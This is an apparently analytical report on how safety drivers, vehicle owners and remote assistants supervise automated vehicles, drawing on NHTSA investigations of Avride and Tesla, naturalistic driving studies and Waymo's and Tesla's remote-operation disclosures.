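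Even if Avride's operators intervened in only one of the 16 crashes, that does not show they were unusually slow. In Chen and Shladover's San Francisco data, the automation had disengaged just before impact in 18% of the supervised crashes. If Avride's true rate were also 18%, there would be about a 19% chance of one intervention or none in 16 crashes.

Human drivers brake when someone turns in front of them, and NHTSA was concerned that Avride's cars failed to do so. The investigators wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride had not commented when Jones reported on the investigation. Part of its defence would presumably be that other road users caused some of the crashes, which is a fair point about who made the first mistake but does not answer NHTSA's concern.

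NHTSA's list of 16 crashes also seems to leave out those in which the Avride car did little wrong. Platform Aeronaut reproduces six Avride reports that NHTSA did not cite. In four of them, the Avride car was stopped, so its operator had little chance to prevent a collision. The list is a selection of possible software failures, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from it without Avride's mileage.

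### Avride's recall and the warning for operators

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company said its cars could veer, merge or swerve into an adjacent lane without leaving a safe distance from a vehicle there. It said these moves could leave the operator "with inadequate time to intervene effectively", whether or not the turn signal was on.

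The company therefore accepted that some of its software's errors were too sudden for a human supervisor to correct. By its own account, even with fully attentive operators, its cars did not meet Koopman and Osyk's condition that a person can correct the software's failures in time.

The recall concerns sideways movements, while NHTSA's list also includes cars that failed to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects, so the recall does not show that lack of time caused every crash. Neither document describes where the operators were looking or when they reacted, so some of the crashes could have involved inattention as well as a software error.

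Avride's first remedy was three software updates released between January and March 2026. They restricted the car's sideways movements and the lanes it could enter, and stopped it from changing lanes when it identified a potential conflict. All the affected cars had the updates by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. Avride's safety board did not decide to file a recall until 13 August, after the company had reviewed its crashes to answer NHTSA's questions.

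Another update warns the operator of a possible collision when the car moves sideways. Avride had installed it on 60% of the fleet by 8 August and aimed to finish by the end of the month. The first three updates should reduce the number of dangerous errors (*e*), and the warning should raise the catch rate (*c*). If the warning also sounds when there is no danger, it could increase needless interventions (*m*).

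How much the warning helps depends on what triggers it. Avride said that its software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". If the warning uses the same software to assess surrounding traffic, it may not activate when that software wrongly classifies the next lane as clear. A separate system, like the Volvo one that Uber switched off, could detect a danger that the main software had missed. Avride did not say whether the warning is independent of the main software or how many seconds it gives the operator.

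Even an independent warning would need to sound early. In the faster lane-change example, a warning half a second before contact would be too late for someone who needs 0.83 seconds to react. For the most abrupt errors, Avride's restrictions on lane changes, if they work, are therefore probably more useful than its warning. The recall report includes no test results or crash counts from after the updates.

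The two documents also give different crash counts. NHTSA counted 16 crashes but listed 18 report numbers, because three of the numbers belong to versions of the same report. Avride wrote that when NHTSA opened the case, it cited 21 incidents reported between December 2025 and April 2026. NHTSA's questions to Avride, sent on 26 June, may have covered five more incidents, and Avride may have applied the later total to the opening date. Neither document confirms this, so 16 is the safer count for the start of the investigation.

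### Tesla's monitors in Austin

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes since its Austin robotaxi service opened in June 2025. Two of them caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The latest five, in December and January, damaged property but injured nobody. Tesla only began counting miles without an employee in the car on 22 January, so most or all of the crashes probably happened with an employee aboard.

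When the service opened, Tesla put its monitors in the front passenger seat, where they could not reach the pedals or steer normally. A monitor there may see a hazard as early as someone in the driver's seat but has fewer ways to avoid it. Comparing their results with those of Uber's or Avride's operators would therefore be misleading unless the crash files recorded where each person sat and which controls they had.

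According to Engadget, citing TechCrunch, the unredacted reports include two crashes in which Tesla robotaxis clipped other vehicles' mirrors and one in which a robotaxi hit a dog that ran into the street. In two other crashes, a monitor was behind the wheel while a remote driver controlled the car, so those crashes provide little evidence of how well monitors supervise the software.

An error of a few inches is enough to hit a mirror, and a monitor who isn't steering may not notice that the gap is too small, especially on the far side of the car. The time a monitor had to react to the dog depended on when the dog became visible. Engadget's account does not say when that was or what the monitors did, so it is not enough to attribute these crashes to inattention or lack of time.

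The Next Web also cites a calculation by the news site Electrek that Tesla's Austin robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. This is weak evidence about the monitors, because unequal reporting may make Tesla's rate look worse and the calculation does not separate the quality of the software from that of the supervision.

### What crash files leave out

Like the San Francisco crash reports, these files leave out the errors that supervisors caught, so they don't show what share of errors supervisors catch. Even if each of Avride's 16 crashes came from an uncaught error, and every uncaught error led to a crash, the operators could have caught 90% of 160 dangerous errors or only half of 32.

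The omission also affects which causes seem common. In an invented example, a fleet makes 100 dangerous errors, and most leave the supervisor enough time to intervene.

| Time left for the supervisor | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Too little for most people | 20 | 2 | 18 |

These supervisors catch 78% of all errors and 95% of those that leave enough time. But 18 of the 22 errors they miss (82%) leave too little time. Someone who read only the crash files could conclude that most errors leave too little time, when only 18% do. Avride's files could be similarly biased towards sudden errors.

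Uber's operators probably prevented some collisions before the fatal crash, which would not appear in crash reports. Its cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times, and their software was poor at predicting pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode across its test sites, but its cars did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. We can't tell from the crash records how much this was due to operators taking over in time, the software handling most pedestrians correctly, or pedestrians keeping out of the way.

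In one of the 37 incidents, an operator took control and steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the Uber test car's lane, but hit a parked car as a result. The intervention may still have prevented a worse crash. In 33 of the other incidents, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind.

The files also leave out errors that safety drivers missed but that did not lead to a crash. Weeks after Tesla's Austin service opened, for example, NHTSA asked the company about videos of robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly.

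Avride reviewed the crashes, its disengagement data and its near-miss records to answer NHTSA's questions, but the recall report does not give the number of dangerous sideways movements that its operators corrected or the time they had to do so.

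## Observation of owners: how ordinary drivers supervise driver assistance

Unlike a safety driver, the owner of a car with driver assistance has no employer to provide training or check recordings of the drive. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues gave volunteers only a brief introduction to Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, because people who bought the car got no extra training either. Owners can also switch the system off when the road looks difficult, whereas a safety driver is there to test it. This freedom may make owners safer, but it also makes their record harder to interpret, because they tend to use the system on easier miles.

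Researchers have filmed small groups of drivers in ordinary traffic. The footage shows the drivers' habits but rarely includes a dangerous failure. NHTSA has files on hundreds of crashes in which supervision failed, but these files don't cover the times it worked.

### Commuters with a weekly day off from automation

For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent cars with driver assistance for six to eight weeks to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City who had never used such a system. The commuters received instruction and an hour of practice on the road, and the researchers encouraged them to use the automation on interstates whenever they felt comfortable. The drivers had it on more than 70% of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the weeks.

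The drivers had to drive without automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Cooper and colleagues compared that day with a day of similar weather when the drivers could use automation, and analysed 297 hours of video in total.

The day without automation matters because drivers used the system less when traffic, weather or road works made driving harder, and they probably also text less in those conditions. If researchers compared automated and manual driving only on days when the driver could choose, automation could appear to cause texting that was actually due to easier driving conditions. The results did depend on which comparison the researchers used.

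| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with driving manually by choice | Compared with the day without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fatigue, such as yawning | More | No significant difference |
| Text messaging | More | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

Several earlier studies found that drivers did more tasks unrelated to driving when automation was on. Cooper and colleagues cite one by Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Some of this increase may come from when drivers choose to switch the system on.

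These results are milder than those from simulators, where drivers detected fewer hazards over a 40-minute automated ride. A commuter in real traffic can turn on the radio or take back the wheel when bored, which many experiments do not allow. The measures also differ, because Cooper and colleagues recorded heavy eyelids and phone use rather than hazard detection, and a driver can look alert and still miss a hazard. They staged no failures, so their study does not show how often drivers catch them.

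The risk of texting may differ with and without automation, even if drivers text equally often. Automation helps by keeping the car in its lane while the driver glances at a phone, but a driver looking at a phone cannot notice a silent failure.

### What changed as drivers got used to the system

The cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by (p = 0.002). Among drivers who got any, the rate ranged from about one every half hour to almost two a minute. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and touched the wheel to silence them. Cooper and colleagues take the increase as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. However, 29 of the 30 drivers had cars that issued warnings when the driver put too little force on the steering wheel. Only the Cadillac, which one person drove, checked the driver's eyes. The increase therefore shows mainly that people held the wheel less, and they may have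 watched the road as much as before.

Smartphone use also rose from week to week, but there was no sign that it rose faster when the automation was on. The drivers may simply have grown comfortable with an unfamiliar car or stopped thinking about the camera.

The same project found some evidence that drivers' attention declined. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested the drivers on two stretches of highway before and after the six to eight weeks of commuting, with a researcher in the car. The behavioural tests suggested that drivers at first paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. By the second round of tests, their attention during automated driving had fallen significantly on the simpler highway. Recordings of brain activity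 showed no such decline.

A loss of attention that appears over weeks, and on the easier road, looks more like complacency than the vigilance decrement, which sets in within half an hour. In surveys, the drivers also said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander. A camera can't record mind wandering, which may be one reason the video results look more reassuring than the drivers' own accounts.

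Most owners have had their cars for much longer than eight weeks, and only 12 drivers supplied video in the eighth week. The volunteers had no at-fault accidents in the previous two years, knew a camera was filming them and had more training than a buyer gets. The researchers also coded only daytime interstate commutes. The study therefore probably makes owners look better than they are, though the encouragement to use the automation may have led some volunteers to use it more than they otherwise would.

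### Hands off the wheel, and the wrong idea of who is steering

Banks and colleagues at the University of Southampton filmed 12 drivers who each spent about 40 minutes in a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire, England. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat. The car used an early version of Autopilot that displayed a message after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a sound 15 seconds later.

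Eleven of the 12 drivers triggered the message at least once. It appeared 20 times, and seven times the driver did not respond until after the sound. Banks and colleagues put the total time without hands on the wheel at 21.75 minutes in about eight hours. This is a minimum, because it counts only 60 seconds for each of the 13 warnings that stopped at the message and 75 seconds for each of the seven that reached the sound, and it leaves out shorter spells.

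Drivers who took both hands off the wheel were not always ignoring the road. One driver missed the message on the instrument display for 15 seconds and seemed to be watching the traffic instead. The sound that followed confused the driver, who took hold of the wheel only after the safety driver intervened. Drivers who are watching the road can miss a warning that appears only on a screen.

Four drivers were wrong about whether Autopilot was on, five times in all. One of them held their hands near the wheel and wanted to see whether the car would take an exit by itself. The driver had not noticed that a slight push on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off, so nobody was steering. The study was too small to show how common such mistakes are, and the researchers asked drivers to switch modes more often than they otherwise would have.

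The same confusion appears in crash data. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its Autopilot investigation, reports that in 111 of the 956 crashes reviewed, the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. Investigators examined 55 of these in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

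NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then turned its own steering off. In the other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Drivers who learn that steering cancels Autopilot have a reason not to touch the wheel, even though they may have to steer in an emergency.

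### How long the hazard was in view

The 956 crashes took place between 2018 and August 2023, and all were initially alleged to involve Autopilot use. NHTSA set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was either not fully engaged or not relevant. In the largest remaining group, 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

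For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Five seconds is usually enough warning to stop. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in that time and can stop in about 60 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the hazard is stationary, the driver has nearly three seconds to react, slightly more than the 2.4 seconds that supervisors took in Merat and Jamson's simulator. The row for two to five seconds is less clear. A driver with that 2.4-second reaction time would need about 4.5 seconds of warning to stop from 65 mph, so some of those crashes may have been hard to avoid completely, though earlier braking would have made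 them less severe.

In 135 crashes where the records showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. For steering, the figure was 78%. These groups must overlap, so at least 60% of the drivers neither braked nor steered until the final second, if at all.

More than half of these hazards were visible for at least five seconds, even though crash files tend to over-represent errors that leave too little time to react. Lack of time explains these crashes much less well than it explains Avride's sudden lane changes. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, but the vehicle logs record braking and steering, not where the driver was looking. Some drivers may have watched the hazard and waited for the car to act, as people did on the test track near Gothenburg.

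Autopilot also did not hand over control in time. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in 2022, it had analysed 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In the collisions with available video, a driver could have seen the scene for about eight seconds before impact.

This evidence does not give a catch rate, because nobody has counted the owners who braked in time. It does show that many owners failed to respond to something in plain view, which is the easier part of the task. When NHTSA closed the case, it concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive operating capabilities, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

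### When Full Self-Driving does not notice that it cannot see

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are different products, so findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other. NHTSA has a separate investigation of how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, which it upgraded to a more detailed engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimates that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million when the preliminary stage began in October 2024. The 3.2 million figure counts cars equipped with the system, including newer models, not cars in which it has failed.

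In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Low sun, fog or dust can spoil a camera's view, so Tesla added software to recognise poor images and alert the driver. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system. NHTSA suspects that in the nine crashes Full Self-Driving lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and that the degradation software either did not recognise the poor visibility or did so too late for the driver to react.

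Drivers can see fog or glare, but they can't tell how well the cameras can see through it. An owner whose car has handled low sun on every earlier commute has no reason to expect it to fail this time. Poor visibility also makes it harder for the driver to spot the vehicle ahead, so the driver and the software may both miss it. The same driver could therefore catch a smaller share of failures in fog than on a clear day. Software that reliably detected when the cameras' view was degraded would warn drivers of some failures that otherwise come without warning. On test tracks, drivers handled such alerts well when they came early enough.

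Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had received the update, and it was examining six more incidents.

The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify such crashes because of limits in its data, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) was already examining why Tesla had submitted crash reports late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

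In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have made these changes because drivers stop heeding an alarm that sounds too often. But the drivers in Warwickshire often missed a silent message and usually responded to a sound, so removing the chime may have made the alert easier to overlook. NHTSA also asked how Tesla had reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this had led the software to miss more real hazards.

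Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation had led to no announced recall by the time of a crash in Fairfield, California, two months later. NHTSA requested the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars in each driving mode, which would help it calculate a crash rate. It did not request mileage in glare, fog or dust, so it would still be unable to calculate a rate for those conditions, just as no rate can be calculated for robotaxis at dusk.

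The letter also lists 15 statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether texting was now allowed, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another post promoted a video in which a driver made espresso and leaned the seat back. A footnote on Tesla's website states that the system needs active supervision, but untrained owners may learn what supervision means from posts like these. Uber told its operators not to use their phones, although it supervised them badly.

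### Two crashes in 2026

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into four closed lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield at freeway speed. California Highway Patrol officers had marked the closure with flares and cones while they investigated a fatal crash. The Tesla hit a patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* adds that two more officers standing behind the patrol car ran clear, and that investigators said the driver was not inebriated.

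The 22-year-old driver told police that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not independently confirmed this (Digital Trends, 2026), and the highway patrol gave no detail on whether the system was engaged throughout (Mint, *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?*, 2026). The car's logs should show whether it was. If the driver's account is correct, the software drove through a marked closure and the monitoring failed to wake him or stop the car. If the system was off, the crash is a case of drowsy driving and isn't evidence about automation.

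Even a confirmed account of a driver sleeping while using the automation would not show that the automation made the driver fall asleep. Cooper and colleagues note that the sleeping drivers in online videos might have dozed off in any car. In a manually driven car, a sleeping driver would probably have left the lane sooner. The automation may prevent that crash but still allow a worse one later.

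*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that investigators had found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash overrode the software, reportedly by pressing the accelerator. If that is right, the intervention apparently did harm, and the crash belongs with the needless interventions (*m*) in the earlier formula rather than with the software errors that drivers missed. The override shows that the driver controlled the car's speed, but not why. The driver might have pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or under a false impression of what the car was doing.

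### Tesla's safety comparison

Tesla publishes crash rates for its cars with and without driver assistance, and claims in one post that using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes driving "even safer". But the crash rate could be lower with the system on even if the system had no effect, because driving with it on may differ from driving with it off in several other ways.

Crash rates can be compared fairly only if they use the same definition of a crash. NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation that Tesla's published rates typically count crashes in which an airbag, seat belt tensioner or similar device fired. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If someone compared a Tesla rate based on airbag crashes with a national rate for all police-reported crashes, a fleet that was no safer than average would appear to crash about 5.6 times less often (1 ÷ 0.18).

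Some crashes may also be missing. Tesla learns of a crash automatically only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not been notified of automatically. Crashes that follow a switch to manual driving are hard to classify. If Autopilot disengages half a second before impact, a count of crashes with the system engaged at impact would leave the crash out, or even attribute it to manual driving.

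The mix of roads can matter just as much. In the invented example below, each type of road has the same crash rate whether the system is on or off.

| | System on | System off |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million highway miles | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million city miles | 4 | 4 |
| Share of miles on highways | 90% | 40% |
| Overall crashes per million miles | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The overall rate is 54% lower with the system on only because of where people use it. Separate figures for highways and city streets would remove most of this effect, but not all. Cooper's commuters turned the automation off more often in heavy traffic, bad weather and road works, even though all the driving was on interstates. Differences between drivers and between older and newer cars can also distort the result.

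Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the car and its driver together. As in the earlier theoretical examples, a car that errs ten times as often as another can have the same crash rate if its driver catches more of the errors. Tesla's figures therefore can't show how well Full Self-Driving would do alone, or how closely owners watch it. If Tesla released enough data to match the roads, drivers and crashes, the figures could show whether owners are safer using the system as they do now.

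The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that studies of Nissan and BMW cars had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Those systems were older and did less than Tesla's Full Self-Driving, so the findings do not show whether Tesla's system does.

### Does driver monitoring help?

Carmakers monitor owners mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel or by filming the face and eyes. A hand resting on the wheel is enough to pass the steering-wheel check, whatever the driver is looking at or thinking about. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that drivers crashed into visible hazards even while meeting Tesla's requirements for engagement.

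Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen these controls. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks and allowed the car to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. Some updated cars would crash even if the remedy worked, so judging it requires knowing whether the crash rate fell.

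Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers. Unlike a steering wheel sensor, it can detect a driver looking down at a phone. But Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway, with two children in the car. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. A member of the US Congress has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers, a tiny number compared with 1.74 million paying users, though most drivers who nod off are not filmed.

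There is better evidence that monitoring changes drivers' behaviour than that it prevents crashes. In Warwickshire, the warning sound got most drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. In Utah, some drivers repeatedly silenced the warnings and carried on as before. On the Gothenburg track, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of them still hit the obstacle. Monitoring probably helps most against long lapses, such as sleep or a handheld phone call, if the camera can see the driver. It can do much less for a driver who is watching the road but trusts the car to brake.

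A carmaker could directly measure how stricter driver monitoring affects crashes by sending the stricter software to a randomly chosen half of its cars a few months before the rest, then comparing how often each half crashed. Choosing the cars at random would deal with the differences in roads and drivers that bias other comparisons. The carmaker would need to count all miles and crashes, including those with the driver assistance system off, because stricter monitoring might lead some people to use the system less. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what reduction in crashes it expected from each relevant update and what reduction, if any, it got.

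## Remote supervision: what workers outside the car can and cannot correct

Human help for a driverless robotaxi usually has to come over a wireless link, from a remote assistant who advises the software or, at Tesla, sometimes from a remote driver.

Much of the public information about remote supervision comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. His office published their replies in one file, which opens with the letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The companies had an interest in reassuring Congress, and most of their claims rest only on their own statements.

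### How a car asks for help

The letters from Waymo, Zoox and Motional, another robotaxi developer, describe much the same procedure:

1. The software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and slows or stops if necessary. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for help even when they could proceed without it.
2. The car sends a request with views from its outside cameras and sensors, and in some cases a proposed plan.
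3. A free worker receives the request. Waymo assigns it only to someone certified for that type of question.
4. The worker answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.
5. The software checks the advice against what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. If advice can't get the car moving, the company may send staff to the scene.

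Waymo's remote workers answer a car's request for help in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most requests before the answer arrives. Network delay is a small part of that time, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters little when the car is stationary.

If the connection fails, the cars are supposed to find a safe place to stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that such a stop is only the least risky option at that moment and may still be dangerous. The remote worker must then find out why the car stopped, check whether the cause has gone, and decide whether moving is safer than staying. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible causes, including sensor faults, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the car. They think errors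 are likely because a demanding problem can arrive suddenly after a quiet spell. They analysed scenarios for private cars and did not measure workers' mistakes, but a robotaxi assistant has to answer many of the same questions.

### Failures that produce no request

According to Waymo's letter, the company's assistants do not monitor its cars for mistakes, so they never learn of a failure that the car does not report.

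If *q* is the share of dangerous errors for which the car asks for help in time, and *r* is the share of those requests that get a correct and timely answer, then:

remote catch rate = q × r

If cars requested help with 30% of their dangerous errors and assistants answered 95% of those requests correctly, the catch rate would be 28.5%. Perfect assistants would raise it only to 30%. A company with these figures would gain far more by improving how well its software detects trouble than by training its assistants. None of the seven letters gives a value for *q* or *r*.

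Sudden hazards leave no time for a car to request remote help. Waymo says it did not design these requests to help avoid collisions. After one of its cars hit the child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, the NTSB reports.

Remote assistance is better suited to hazards that develop slowly. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio, for example, had detected the danger and could have stopped to ask a remote worker for help.

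### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped and requested remote help, and a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. According to NTSB's preliminary report, the car was on East Oltorf Street, approaching a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, in daylight and clear weather.

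Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, and the assistant, also in Novi, replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The software had selected the right action, but the assistant's answer led the car to commit a traffic violation. So remote assistance can cause errors as well as correct them, much as a safety driver can cause a crash by braking needlessly. The immediate cause here also differed from that of the fault in Waymo's school-bus recall, where the software itself selected the move out of the way.

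All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from his office, argues that the Austin event casts doubt on this. It does, although the software may be better at rejecting some kinds of bad advice than others. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist regardless of what the assistant suggested. In Austin, the car asked the assistant about the very fact it was unsure of, so it had less independent evidence for rejecting the reply.

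Markey's staff also ask whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether network delay had made the information the assistant saw out of date. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines does not explain this mistake. Delay probably does not explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. NTSB's account does not describe what was on the assistant's screen. The assistant may have answered "No" because the signals were hard to see, because they were clear but the assistant read them too hastily, or because the tool was badly designed.

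### Tesla's remote drivers

A remote driver has a harder job than a remote assistant because both the images and the driver's commands arrive late. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla gave no figure for its delay. Motional, which does not drive its cars remotely, reported 300 milliseconds from car to worker and 80 milliseconds back. With those delays, a car at 9 mph would travel about five feet before a command took effect, plus the distance it covered while the driver reacted.

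In its letter, Tesla calls remote driving a last resort. Workers can first give the car advice, change its route, restart its systems or nudge it a short distance. A remote driver can take control only at 2 mph or less, after the connection passes a quality check, and cannot exceed 10 mph.

Five crashes under remote control had become public by November 2026. The details below come from Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

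| Date | City | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | A temporary construction barricade |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | A hidden tree stump |
| August 2026 | Dallas | 0.4 mph | A parked SUV |
| August 2026 | Austin | 1 mph | A dumpster |

In July 2025, a Tesla in-car monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote driver accelerated, turned left and hit a fence, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver took over while the car was stopped and drove it straight into a barricade. The other three crashes caused only property damage.

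It is slightly less certain that a remote operator was driving in the Houston case. In the narrative reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), Tesla wrote that the car entered a grassy slope while being "supported remotely" and hit the stump as the "remote assistance operator" continued to recover it. Tesla entered a remote operator in the driver field, but that entry could mean either a remote driver or an assistant. Electrek is probably right that the operator was driving, since Tesla also wrote that the operator "made contact" with the stump.

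Noah Goodall, an independent researcher quoted in WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, said the two earliest crashes raised questions about the remote driver's view and the delay. Delay is the weaker explanation for the Dallas and August Austin crashes, because at 1 mph a delay like Motional's adds less than seven inches of travel. The Dallas car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the Austin car was between a utility pole and a dumpster, so the remote drivers may have misjudged a narrow gap. A person in the car could have leaned out or got out to check.

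Tesla's crash reports include five remote interventions, and Electrek remarks that all of them ended in a collision. Crash reports leave out interventions that did not end in one, and Tesla does not disclose how often its remote workers take over, so the five crashes could have come from 50 interventions or 50,000.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of Tesla, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes up to September. Remote driving therefore accounts for about 12% of the crashes. Remote drivers almost certainly cover far less than 12% of the fleet's miles, so their crash rate per mile is probably much higher than the software's. But they take over where the software is already stuck, often in a tight space, so the comparison is weak evidence of which drives better on the same stretch of road.

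The blog's review of more than 2,700 crash reports by Waymo and Zoox also found no case of remote driving. Waymo does have a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026, the company told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### What the companies disclosed about staffing

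Waymo, the only company to give a headcount, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Some cars would have been charging or parked, so there were fewer active cars per assistant. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per assistant per hour. The fleet has since grown, and the February figure may be out of date.

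The table combines the companies' letters with later answers that they gave to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Where remote workers are | US driving licence | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Required | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Required | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | Held by all but a few with disabilities | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
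| Nuro | United States | Required | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Required, for at least three years | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Not required of overseas staff, about half the total | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Held by all staff | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's staff object most strongly to Waymo's overseas workers, who hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for a team in the United States. Workers do need to know American rules to answer a car's query about a school bus. But the only wrong answer described in detail came from a worker in Michigan, so requiring an American licence would not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

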